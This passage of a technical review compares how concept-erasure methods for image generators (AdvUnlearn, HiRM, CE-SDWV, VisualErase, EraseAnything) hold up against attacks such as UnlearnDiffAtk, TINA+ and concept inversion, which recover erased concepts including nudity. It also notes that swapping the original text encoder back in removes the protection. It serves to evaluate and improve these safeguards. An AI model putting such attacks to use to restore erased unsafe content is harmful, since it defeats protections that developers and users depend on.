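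Even an untrained network can reconstruct a picture from its inverted latent. For example, if a network always predicted zero noise, each inversion step would only multiply the latent by $C_1$. The final latent would be the encoded picture with smaller values, and sampling from it would scale them back up. For a 512-pixel image, the latent that sampling starts from has 16,384 numbers, as many as the encoded picture, so it can hold the whole picture, whereas a learned word embedding has only 768 numbers.

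TINA+ tries to exclude such paths by checking the latent's squared length. On a genuine diffusion path, the expected value at step $t$ is

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

where $z_0$ is the encoded picture, $D$ is how many numbers it has, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from one towards zero as noise increases. The squared length should normally grow towards $D$, but in the random network it shrank. TINA+ penalises a latent whose squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below $m_t$. It also skips the earliest steps by starting from a copy of the picture with real noise added.

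These changes reduced the random network's ASR to 0% for both Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. On the erased models, the ASR for Van Gogh changed by at most ten points, so the correction had little effect on trained networks. In PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, ESD had reduced the rate of parachutes to zero on ordinary prompts, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 images. *VisualErase* (2026) uses TINA+ to test its own eraser.

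### Testing a text-encoder eraser

The twelve erasers attacked in *TINA+* include AdvUnlearn, which has text-encoder and U-Net versions. The paper does not specify the version. UnlearnDiffAtk's low scores suggest the text-encoder one, since Zhang and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn's adversarial training worked better on the text encoder. The table compares AdvUnlearn with ESD and with ScissorHands, which changes the denoiser. Each cell gives the ASR for UnlearnDiffAtk, then for TINA+.

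| Erased concept | AdvUnlearn | ESD | ScissorHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 23.2% → 92.4% | 76.1% → 86.4% | – |
| Van Gogh style | 2% → 68% | 32% → 60% | – |
| Church | 8% → 92% | 66% → 90% | 4% → 90% |
| Garbage truck | 8% → 80% | 32% → 74% | 6% → 84% |
| Parachute | 16% → 88% | 58% → 84% | 24% → 90% |
| Tench | 2% → 80% | 46% → 64% | 6% → 80% |

The prediction for text-encoder erasers holds for AdvUnlearn. It resisted adversarial prompts much better than ESD, but TINA+ succeeded slightly more often against AdvUnlearn than against ESD on all six concepts. However, most of those differences come to a few images, and ScissorHands shows the same pattern although it edits the denoiser. TINA+ recovered concepts from nearly every eraser, so one can infer little from these results about which component AdvUnlearn changed.

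The tables also lack a score for the unedited model. If AdvUnlearn left the denoiser unchanged, it should score about the same as the unedited model, and any lower score would show how much the edited encoder's output for an empty prompt matters.

AdvUnlearn's resistance to text attacks is also narrower than it appears from the table. The conference paper measured a 76.8% success rate for concept inversion on nudity, higher than for any of the other seven erasers, even though the learned embedding has to pass through the text encoder. If the attack was run on the version with the edited text encoder, the edit protects much better against prompts found by searching over words than against embeddings that can take any value.

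### How much an unfinished image already contains

Completion, in-painting and inversion all give the erased model information about the concept, so the model may only be finishing or copying what it received. Weng and colleagues accept that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information", and the results of their proposed defence, IRECE, support this explanation. IRECE uses cross-attention maps to locate the concept in the latent and replaces those regions with fresh noise at one step, without changing any weights. With white-box inversion and an empty prompt, this reduced the recovery rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE. Much of the recovery therefore depended on information already in the latent.

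The random network in the *TINA+* experiments answers only part of the objection, because it cannot denoise. A better control would be a network trained without the concept. It would have learned edges, textures and faces, and could probably follow a plausible denoising path to a picture of an unfamiliar person. The check on squared length would not detect this, since it tests only one property of the latent.

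*TINA+* also found that the starting latents for four erased objects looked alike, while the activations they produced inside the erased U-Nets formed a separate cluster for each object. This is weak evidence that the U-Nets still store the concepts, because the pictures being reconstructed also differ by object.

However, the unfinished image cannot explain all of the results. In Lu and colleagues' completion test, every eraser finished images begun by the same original model. After ten steps, the task vector model finished 6.1% of them as the erased concept and ESD-x finished 54.8%, so the ESD-x network must have contributed something. The task vector model could still draw other things, scoring 60.4% on unrelated concepts. Differences between erasers are therefore better evidence than the recovery rates themselves. TINA's failures on STEREO also show that the network matters, because the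 images kept the layout of the Van Gogh pictures but lost the brushwork and colours.

A low completion rate is also ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues kept the text prompt while the erased model finished the image. If Lu and colleagues did the same, an edit that steers strongly away from the concept's name could override the unfinished image even if the network can still draw the concept. Repeating the completions with an empty prompt would show whether the task vector removed that ability or only steered more strongly away from the name.

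## Erasing in the text encoder compared with erasing in the U-Net

Most of the comparisons so far changed the loss and the component together, so they can't show which change made an eraser robust. The AdvUnlearn experiments come closer to separating the two effects, because Zhang and colleagues trained the U-Net and the text encoder with the same loss and then ran the same attack on both.

The text encoder is a practical place to erase concepts because it has fewer parameters than the U-Net, so it trains faster, and many image generators use the same one. Farashah and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a few components of the text encoder hold the information about a visual attribute, while in the U-Net that information is spread across many parts. Erasing a concept may therefore require changing less in the encoder than in the U-Net.

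### How AdvUnlearn trains against attacks

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where developers attack a classifier during training and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. AdvUnlearn applies the idea to concept erasure with two nested optimisations. The inner one uses P4D's objective to search for a prompt $c^*$ that brings the concept back, but the result doesn't have to consist of real words. The search puts a learned vector in front of the concept's name at the input of the text encoder and improves that vector by gradient descent. The outer optimisation then changes the model's weights to erase whatever the search found:

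$$\min_\theta \; \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_0(x_t,\tilde c)\big\|^2$$

The first term is the ESD loss with the attack in place of the concept's name. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, penalizes changes to the model's predictions on 243 unrelated prompts $\tilde c$. Each prompt is "a photo of" followed by the name of an object, and a large language model filtered out those that might lead to the erased concept. Training repeats the two steps 1,000 times, each time with a new attack from a random start and five of the unrelated prompts.

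The search takes most of the time. With 30 search steps, each round took 78.57 seconds and the full training took about 22 hours. Using one step cut the time per round to 12.13 seconds but raised the attack success rate (ASR) on nudity from 21.13% to 28.87%.

When AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder, the U-Net stays frozen, so the prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)$ is the original U-Net's output for the vectors the new encoder produces. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by mapping the concept's name, and the adversarial prompts built around it, to vectors from which the original U-Net generates something else.

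### One loss on two components

Zhang and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested each resulting model with UnlearnDiffAtk on 142 prompts. AT-ESD is their name for adversarial training of the U-Net without the penalty.

| Method | Component trained | Adversarial training | Penalty | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | No | No | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | No | No | 73.24% | 18.18 |
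| AT-ESD | U-Net | Yes | No | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | Yes | Yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | No | No | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

On the U-Net, adversarial training reduced attack success rate (ASR) by 30 points but made the images much worse. The penalty restored most of the image quality but raised ASR by 21 points. The U-Net version of AdvUnlearn has an ASR only 8 points lower than plain ESD's, and its FID is slightly worse.

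The two AdvUnlearn rows give the fairest comparison of components, because their FIDs differ by only 0.54. The attack worked on 92 of the 142 prompts when AdvUnlearn had trained the U-Net and on 30 when it had trained the text encoder, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

In the ESD rows, the text encoder resists this attack even without adversarial training, but plain ESD applied to it ruined the images. The encoder processes every prompt, and the ESD loss does not constrain how it treats prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

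The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training on the encoder because it doesn't include an encoder trained with the penalty but without attacks. The weaker result with one search step suggests that training with strong attacks helps, but the difference is 8 points, compared with 44 points between the text encoder and the U-Net.

The form of the training attack also mattered. Placing the learned vector in front of the concept's name gave 21.13%, while replacing the name gave 36.63% and adding the vector to the name's embedding gave 45.07%. UnlearnDiffAtk also puts its tokens in front of the prompt, so part of the advantage may come from training on the same kind of attack as the test.

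### What FID misses

Edits to the text encoder and the U-Net can have equal FIDs without doing equal damage. An unchanged U-Net can generate a realistic image from a slightly wrong encoding of the prompt, so an edit to the encoder is more likely to lower the CLIP score than to worsen the FID. Zhang and colleagues compare the two components by FID only, but elsewhere they report CLIP scores of 0.290 for the AdvUnlearn encoder, 0.302 for ESD on the U-Net and 0.311 for the unedited model.

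They also varied which unrelated prompts the penalty protects. Some sets named objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and others named objects from COCO.

| Unrelated prompts | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects, unfiltered | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet objects, filtered | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO objects, unfiltered | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
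| COCO objects, filtered | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The attack success rate varied by 30 points, while FID barely changed. The CLIP score fell steadily as robustness improved, so making the encoder more robust weakened the match between images and prompts, which FID hardly measures.

Raising the penalty weight $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 had a similar effect, increasing the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 and ASR from about 13% to 36.63%. The standard setting for nudity, 0.3, is a compromise between a high CLIP score and a low ASR.

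In these extra runs, three versions of the encoder have CLIP scores of about 0.30, close to ESD's 0.302, which allows a stricter comparison. Their ASRs are 36.63%, 45.07% and 51.41%, which are 22 to 37 points lower than the 73.24% for ESD on the U-Net. This gap is smaller than the 52 points between ESD and the standard AdvUnlearn encoder. The comparison is still rough, because the unrelated prompts differ and ESD on the U-Net had no adversarial training.

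### How much of the encoder has to change

The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x has 12 layers, each with self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network. Zhang and colleagues trained only the first $N$ layers and varied $N$. For nudity, robustness increased with the number of layers trained, and training only the first few did not protect adequately. For styles and objects, training the first layer alone was enough.

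An earlier paper, *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, reached a different result with a much shorter training run. Fuchi and Takagi trained the encoder for a few seconds on four images of a concept, to make it worse at describing them. When they updated only the first self-attention layer, the cartoon dog Snoopy remained. Updating all the feed-forward networks removed him, and adding the last self-attention layer removed him sooner. Even the full method failed on churches and parachutes. Zhang and colleagues erased both by editing the encoder, with ASRs of 6% for churches and 14% for parachutes.

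Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, showed that a single block can be enough for nudity too. Their method, HiRM, trains only the first block of the encoder but computes the loss at the output of the last:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\|h_i - s\,r_i\big\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the last block's output for token $i$ of a prompt with the concept, $r_i$ is a target vector, $s$ sets the target's strength and $T$ is the number of tokens. HiRM-R uses random directions as targets, while HiRM-S uses the outputs for a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Nudity has no obvious broader concept, so HiRM-S encodes a nudity prompt and subtracts the direction that Ring-A-Bell uses to add nudity.

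It matters that the loss is applied at a different block from the one being trained. In a preliminary test, Lee and colleagues pushed the first block's output towards random directions. On 931 prompts from I2P, the share of nude images fell from 24.81% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187. With the loss at the last block, the share was 2.47% and the CLIP score was about 0.30. They explain that early blocks hold partial features shared by many concepts, and later blocks combine these into a particular meaning. Nudity depends on combinations of features such as posture and exposed skin, so it is harder to isolate in the early blocks.

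Under UnlearnDiffAtk, HiRM-R had an ASR of 22.54% and HiRM-S had 19.01%, compared with 21.13% for AdvUnlearn. The unedited model's ASR was 78.17% in this test but 100% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the results are better compared as shares of the unedited model's ASR. By that measure, HiRM-R is at 29% and HiRM-S at 24%, slightly worse than AdvUnlearn's 21%. This comparison is still loose because Lee and colleagues did not run AdvUnlearn themselves.

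The image quality scores are also inconclusive. HiRM-S has an FID of 6.75, far below the 16.70 reported for the unedited model in the AdvUnlearn paper. The HiRM results include no FID for the unedited model, which suggests that the 6.75 measures distance from that model's images instead of from real photographs. HiRM-S lowered the CLIP score from 0.315 to 0.306.

HiRM uses no adversarial training, so a text-encoder eraser can resist this attack without such training. But editing the encoder isn't enough. Diff-QuickFix, which changes one matrix in the first self-attention layer with an exact formula, much as UCE does in cross-attention, had an ASR of 53.52% in the same test. The loss and how much of the encoder can change make a large difference to resistance among text-encoder erasers, as they do among cross-attention erasers.

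### Removing the concept from the encoder's output

*CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) leaves all the weights unchanged and edits the vectors that the text encoder produces for each prompt. This isn't strictly erasing in the text encoder, but it protects the model at the same point.

The method first describes the concept by a small set of directions. Tu and colleagues had GPT-4 write words related to nudity and sentences containing them, encoded the sentences, and collected 4,769 output vectors from the relevant words and the end of each sentence. A singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in a set of vectors by how much of the set they account for, then gave the five strongest directions. For every token of a new prompt, the method removes these directions. It does so through another decomposition with the new vector added, but one extra vector among thousands turned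 the directions by only 0.0056 degrees on average. The edit is therefore almost exactly

$$c_i' \approx c_i - V_k V_k^{\top} c_i$$

where the columns of $V_k$ are the five directions. This differs from UCE, whose edit fades as the input moves away from the erased concept's vector. CE-SDWV removes the whole component along the five directions, whatever the wording. An attacker needs an encoding that has no useful component there and still makes the U-Net draw nudity.

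Removing directions also damages other content, so a last step repairs the vectors during the later part of sampling. It moves them towards what the original prompt would have produced, but only in directions outside the five that were removed. Across all 4,703 I2P prompts, the unedited model produced 743 detections of body parts, and the full method reduced this to 84. Without the repair step the count was 78, but FID was worse, at 16.89 instead of 13.66. Letting the repair step also use the five removed directions raised the count to 134.

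Under UnlearnDiffAtk, CE-SDWV had an ASR of 8.47%, an FID of 16.97 and a CLIP score of 0.307. By these numbers it is more robust than AdvUnlearn and does less damage to image generation. But Tu and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so the comparison combines separate experiments. They report 142 test prompts, but the ASR may come from a smaller set, since 12 successes out of 142 would be 8.45% and 10 out of 118 would be 8.47%.

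The bigger uncertainty is whether the attack's search took its gradients through the edit. Tu and colleagues describe the tokens and target images they used, but not this detail. Chin and colleagues found that steering during sampling can interfere with the search and make a model look safer than it is. An edit that changes the vectors at every prompt could have the same effect. A search that accounts for the five directions would be a stronger test.

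### Using the edited encoder with other models

Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder with Stable Diffusion 1.4, then put it into other models without further training. These included DreamShaper and Protogen, which are community-made variants of Stable Diffusion.

| Model | ASR, own encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 16.70 | 19.34 |
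| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |

The protection carried over fully to Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose U-Net is very similar, but only partly to the other two. With DreamShaper, the attack kept about two thirds of its original success. This fits the training, in which the encoder learned to produce vectors that don't lead one particular U-Net to generate nudity. A U-Net trained differently may still generate it from some of those vectors. The edit therefore didn't simply remove the concept from the encoder's output, and how well it works depends on the U-Net that receives that output.

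Replacing the CLIP encoder also gives only partial protection when the model has a second text encoder. Flux, a newer generator with a transformer as its denoiser, reads the prompt with both CLIP and T5, a larger language model. Lee and colleagues replaced only the CLIP encoder with their HiRM-R version, and ASR on three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 87–88% to 38–44%. The unmodified T5 encoder probably still encodes the concept. Applying Ablating Concepts to Flux's denoiser instead lowered ASR to 6–12%.

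Edits to the two components worked better together than apart. The table gives the ASR on Ring-A-Bell prompts of 16 and 77 tokens.

| Eraser on Flux's denoiser | Alone, 16 tokens | With HiRM-R, 16 tokens | Alone, 77 tokens | With HiRM-R, 77 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.05% | 12.63% | 32.63% | 4.21% |
| EraseAnything | 29.47% | 3.16% | 26.32% | 3.16% |
| Ablating Concepts | 11.58% | 3.16% | 6.32% | 2.11% |

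The CLIP scores changed by at most 0.001. The gain did not appear in every test. On a different set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, the ASR of Ablating Concepts rose from 3.20% to 4.40% with HiRM-R added. As with AdvUnlearn, part of the gain may come from Ring-A-Bell's search using the wrong encoder, so a new search against the combined model would be better evidence.

### Ways around an edited encoder

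The attack success rates (ASRs) from UnlearnDiffAtk are all for attacks that produce real tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested the AdvUnlearn encoder against concept inversion, which learns a new word embedding from images.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
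| Tench | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

Concept inversion did better on all six concepts. Two other attacks that search over words, PEZ and PH2P, never got above 6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger search space of continuous vectors. The learned embedding still has to pass through the edited encoder, which AdvUnlearn had trained against continuous vectors, but those vectors always came before the concept's name, while concept inversion works without the name. The conference version of *TINA+* had earlier measured 76.8% for concept inversion on nudity, almost twice the 39.44% here, so the true weakness may be larger.

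Someone with the weights can bypass the edited encoder by restoring the original. AdvUnlearn doesn't change the U-Net, so the result is exactly the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has an ASR of 100%. This follows from the method's design and needs no attack. The same applies to HiRM, and with CE-SDWV the user only has to skip the editing step.

This objection matters little in practice for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the original version of every component is public. It matters more when a developer releases only the erased version of a new model. Outsiders then can't get the original weights of a modified denoiser, but they can download the original of a standard text encoder, such as the OpenAI CLIP encoder that few-shot unlearning starts from.

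Users can't replace any part of a model that a company keeps behind a website. They also can't run UnlearnDiffAtk, which needs the model's gradients. For an encoder edit, a low ASR is therefore most useful as an estimate of how well a hosted model would withstand users who search for prompts, based on a stronger attack than those users can run.

The unchanged U-Net also matters when interpreting probes that start from a partly formed image. Lee and colleagues tested HiRM-S with two probes from Lu and colleagues. A classifier recognised the erased object in 9.4% of images when the original model ran the first steps, and in 7.0% when noise was added during sampling. Both rates are less than a third of ESD-u's in the same tests. HiRM-S also scored 81.1% on unrelated concepts, about 11 percentage points more than ESD-u.

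The HiRM-S model keeps the original U-Net, which can still draw all of these concepts, so its low scores must come from the vectors that the edited encoder supplies during the remaining steps. A low completion rate therefore does not prove that a denoiser has lost a concept, even if the eraser changed the denoiser. *TINA+* avoids much of the encoder's influence by using an empty prompt, which may be why it succeeded so often against AdvUnlearn.

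## Erasing in different layers of the denoiser

Zhang and colleagues compared the text encoder with the U-Net as a whole, but most erasers train only some of the U-Net's layers. *VisualErase* compares a wider range of these layer choices than Lu and colleagues did in their tests of ESD-x and ESD-u. It applies the same training loss to six sets of U-Net layers and tests each resulting model against attacks that work through the prompt and attacks that use no prompt.

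### Training on pairs of pictures

VisualErase trains on pictures of the concept paired with edited versions that lack it. For Van Gogh's style, the team used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to redraw each of 100 source pictures ten times as a realistic scene with the same layout.

Write $z$ for the latent of the Van Gogh picture and $z'$ for the latent of its realistic counterpart. Adding noise $\epsilon$ for step $t$ gives $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ come from the noise schedule. Any noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ then implies a clean picture, $(z_t - \sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$. VisualErase uses the prediction for which the implied picture is the counterpart:

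$$\epsilon^* = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z'}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}(z - z')$$

The right-hand side is the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures. The denoiser therefore learns to remove the style as if it were part of the noise. The full loss has three terms:

$$\lambda_c\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon^*\big\|^2 + \lambda_u\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)-\epsilon^*\big\|^2 + \lambda_r\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z'_t,c_r)-\epsilon_0(z'_t,c_r)\big\|^2$$

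The $\lambda_c$ term (the conditional branch) trains the denoiser on a noisy picture with its prompt, and the $\lambda_u$ term (the unconditional branch) trains it on the same noisy picture with an empty prompt. The retention term keeps the model close to the frozen original on the realistic counterparts, with one of the two prompts chosen at random.

The unconditional branch affects text-free recovery the most. The team trained the same attention layers with different parts of the loss, then attacked each model with TINA+, the text-free attack. An attack succeeds if a style classifier's top prediction is Van Gogh.

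| Parts of the loss | TINA+ ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 76% | 14.0 |
| Conditional branch | 66% | 16.0 |
| Unconditional branch | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both branches | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both branches and retention | 0% | 14.7 |

With the conditional branch alone, the attack still recovered the style in 33 of 50 cases, only five fewer than on the unedited model. ESD and Ablating Concepts, whose losses also rely on prompts that name the concept, scored 60% and 72% in the same test. Their failures against TINA+ may therefore be due more to the training loss than to the layers they change. AdvUnlearn's 68% is close to the unedited model's score, as expected if it changed only the text encoder.

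The unconditional branch trains on noisy Van Gogh pictures with an empty prompt, and TINA+ also starts from a picture of the concept with an empty prompt. This similarity may help VisualErase resist TINA+, even though its training uses no attack outputs. VisualErase and TINA+ also come from largely the same researchers. A different text-free test, such as finishing an image that the original model began, would show how far the protection extends.

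### One loss on six sets of layers

In the next comparison, the team kept the complete loss and varied which U-Net weights it trained. Each attention layer has query, key, value and output matrices. The attack success rates (ASRs) are for UnlearnDiffAtk and TINA+.

| Layers trained | Weights trained | UnlearnDiffAtk ASR | TINA+ ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 0 | 96% | 76% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
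| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 million | 2% | 46% | 21.1 | 26.1 |
| All cross-attention | 44.0 million | 0% | 2% | 17.4 | 26.7 |
| Self-attention | 49.6 million | 6% | 0% | 14.2 | 26.6 |
| All attention | 93.5 million | 0% | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |
| Everything except cross-attention | 815.4 million | 2% | 0% | 14.5 | 26.5 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 million | 0% | 0% | 14.4 | 26.5 |

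UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in zero to three of 50 attempts (0% to 6%) against each of the six versions, so chance could explain all of the differences. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 23 of 50 cases when the team trained only the cross-attention keys and values, and in at most one case for each other set of layers.

Training only the key and value matrices in cross-attention gives much less resistance than training all of cross-attention. The key and value matrices process only the prompt's vectors, while the query and output matrices process information from the image. With an empty prompt, the keys and values are the same for every image, so training only their matrices can change this fixed set of vectors but not how the layer processes the image. This probably explains why also training the query and output matrices reduced TINA+'s success from 46% to 2%, although the team did not test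 them separately.

This result changes what the component hypothesis predicts for erasers that edit only cross-attention. A signal in the latent passes through cross-attention, because the latent supplies the queries. UCE and the usual version of Ablating Concepts don't edit the query matrix, so they leave that route unchanged. An eraser that trains whole cross-attention layers can block it if the loss covers noisy images of the concept given without a prompt.

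The choice between cross-attention and the remaining layers also mattered less here than it did for ESD. In Lu and colleagues' tests, an ESD-x model completed many more partly formed images of the erased concept than an ESD-u model did. With the VisualErase loss, training all of cross-attention and training everything else gave almost equal success rates under each attack. The two experiments used different attacks and concepts, but they suggest that the gap between ESD-x and ESD-u depends partly on ESD's loss.

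Training more layers to erase Van Gogh's style did not worsen image quality. Training only the cross-attention keys and values gave the worst FID, 21.1, and training all of cross-attention gave 17.4. The four versions that include self-attention have FIDs between 14.2 and 14.7, close to the unedited model's 14.0, although they range from 49.6 to 859.3 million trained weights. Erasing a style through matrices that process only the prompt may require changes that affect many unrelated images. If the team kept the training settings from its all-attention version throughout, some of the damage may also come from using settings poorly suited to smaller sets of weights.

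### Nudity gives a different result for image quality

The team ran a shorter comparison on nudity, using 109 pairs of pictures in which an inpainting model had added clothes. They did not test a version that trained only cross-attention or only self-attention, and they reported no UnlearnDiffAtk scores for the different sets of layers.

| Layers trained | Weights trained | TINA+ ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
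| All attention | 93.5 million | 6.8% | 15.5 |
| Everything except cross-attention | 815.4 million | 0.8% | 16.7 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 million | 0.8% | 16.3 |
| Selected 10% of weights outside cross-attention | 81.5 million | 0.0% | 15.5 |

For nudity, training more layers made recovery rarer but raised FID by about one point. The team's explanation is that attention layers alone may not capture nudity, because it varies more in pose, anatomy and rendering than a painting style does.

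The last row suggests that a large edit isn't necessary. The team ranked the weights outside cross-attention by the size of their gradients under the two redirection branches, then trained only the top tenth. This version was as resistant to TINA+ as the version with ten times as many trained weights, and it had a lower FID. The useful weights may be spread across several kinds of layer, in which case comparing whole layer types is too coarse to find them.

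The nudity scores depend heavily on how the team defined a successful attack. Instead of NudeNet alone, it used a stricter evaluator that combines NudeNet with a vision-language model and counts an attack as successful only if explicit anatomy is recognisable. Clothing, mosaics and strong blur count as successful erasure, and VisualErase sometimes produces a censor-like blur. Against the final model, TINA+ had a success rate of 0% under the strict evaluator and 19.5% under NudeNet, and UnlearnDiffAtk had rates of 0% and 30.5%.

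NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images after UnlearnDiffAtk, including pictures of armour, puppets and covered people. The strict evaluator tends to undercount, and it missed four of the 19 explicit pictures in its calibration set. By its count, TINA+ reached only 42.4% on the unedited model, so the 6.8% for the all-attention version is about a sixth of the unedited model's rate.

### SuMa's test of cross-attention

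The supplement to *SuMa* reports an ablation under the heading "Modify Cross-Attn Only", which suggests another comparison of layers. The attack success rate for Van Gogh was 76% with one loss and 5% with a second loss added. Whether this difference comes from the choice of layers depends on which weights each loss trains.

SuMa uses repeated Textual Inversion to learn words that span what it calls the target subspace. The subspace loss $L_{\text{Sub}}$ maps this subspace onto a reference subspace, and SuMa measures the positions of the subspaces at the output of the cross-attention key matrices. Judging by the heading, this loss alone changes only cross-attention.

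The second loss, $L_{\text{CA}}$, comes from Ablating Concepts. Kumari and colleagues applied it both to the cross-attention keys and values and to the full U-Net, but the SuMa supplement does not specify which weights this loss trains. If it trains only cross-attention, the ablation compares one loss with two losses on the same component. If it trains the full U-Net, both the loss and the layers differ.

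The supplement also tests Ablating Concepts alone, which helps separate the effects of the two losses. The scores below are averages over three concepts in each group. The supplement does not name the attack used to test the subspace loss, but seven of the nine combined scores match its concept inversion results for the full method, so the columns are probably comparable.

| Concepts | Unedited model | Ablating Concepts alone | Subspace loss alone | Both losses |
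|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (English springer, garbage truck, golf ball) | 83% | 77% | 33% | 11% |
| People (David Beckham, Elon Musk, Adam Lambert) | 91% | 86% | 66% | 9% |
| Characters (Mickey Mouse, R2D2, Grumpy Cat) | 96% | 96% | 43% | 16% |
| Van Gogh style | – | – | 76% | 5% |

Ablating Concepts alone barely resisted concept inversion. The subspace loss alone helped considerably with objects and characters, but much less with people and Van Gogh's style. Together the two losses did far better than either one. So the 71-point difference for Van Gogh reflects the benefit of combining the losses, and doesn't measure how much worse an eraser does when it edits only cross-attention.

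When the erased concept was a person, the SuMa team found that a word learned on the model trained with the subspace loss alone produced the person in that model but not in the original. Pham and colleagues had found that words learned on other erased models also worked in the original. The SuMa team suggests that inversion collects the model's remaining knowledge of related concepts and rebuilds the person from it. The effect appeared only for people, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it shows that a learned word can depend on how a particular eraser changed the model.

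### Why Flux has no separate cross-attention

In Stable Diffusion 1.x, an erasure method can target either cross-attention or the rest of the denoiser because cross-attention has its own layers. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *EraseAnything* that Flux has no explicit cross-attention layers. Flux's denoiser predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should move from noise towards an image.

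Flux has 19 dual-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. The vectors from its T5 text encoder enter the same sequence as the image patches, while CLIP supplies a coarser summary of the prompt by another route. In a dual-stream block, text tokens and image patches have their own query and key matrices but share one attention calculation. Apart from a scaling factor, this joint attention is

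$$W = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\begin{bmatrix}Q_{\text{text}}\\ Q_{\text{image}}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}K_{\text{text}}\\ K_{\text{image}}\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\right)$$

Some entries of $W$ link image patches to words, as cross-attention does, and others link image patches to each other, as self-attention does. The same softmax normalises both, so lowering a patch's attention to a word raises its attention to everything else.

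Joint attention also lets words attend to image patches, so a word's vector can change from block to block as it picks up information from the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, every cross-attention layer receives the same vectors $c_i$ from the text encoder, and UCE's exact solution relies on this. In Flux, only the first block receives the encoder's output unchanged, so a UCE edit for later blocks has no single fixed input.

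ESD-x and ESD-u have no exact equivalents in Flux either. A developer can train the text-side matrices, the image-side matrices, or every matrix in chosen blocks, but none of these choices divides the network the way the U-Net split does. Training the text-side matrices is probably closest to ESD-x, but those matrices also control how words attend to one another and to the image.

### What older erasers achieve on Flux

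Gao, Lu and colleagues found that they could still locate a concept in Flux. The columns of $W$ for a word's tokens show where the word affects the image, and setting them to zero removed the concept. But misspelling the word or adding letters around it brought the concept back, so they trained small adapters instead, in a method called EraseAnything. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), one level of the training combines an ESD loss with a penalty on attention to the concept's tokens, and the other protects unrelated concepts.

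Two later papers measured how well erasers on Flux resist attack. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack ReFlux, and *Revoking Amnesia* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RevAm. Both papers used the same 109 nudity prompts and have identical baseline scores, so they are not independent checks of the erasers. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which NudeNet detected nudity.

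| Eraser on Flux | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux | RevAm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 44.0% | 40.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ablating Concepts | 32.1% | 27.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| ESD, guidance 1 | 21.1% | 11.0% | 76.1% | 86.2% | 95.4% |
| ESD, guidance 3 | 14.7% | 18.3% | 70.6% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| EraseAnything | 29.4% | 29.4% | 82.6% | 89.0% | 97.3% |
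| EAP | 44.0% | 35.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 100% |
| MACE | 30.3% | 32.1% | 79.8% | 85.3% | – |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1% | 11.9% | 64.2% | 72.5% | – |

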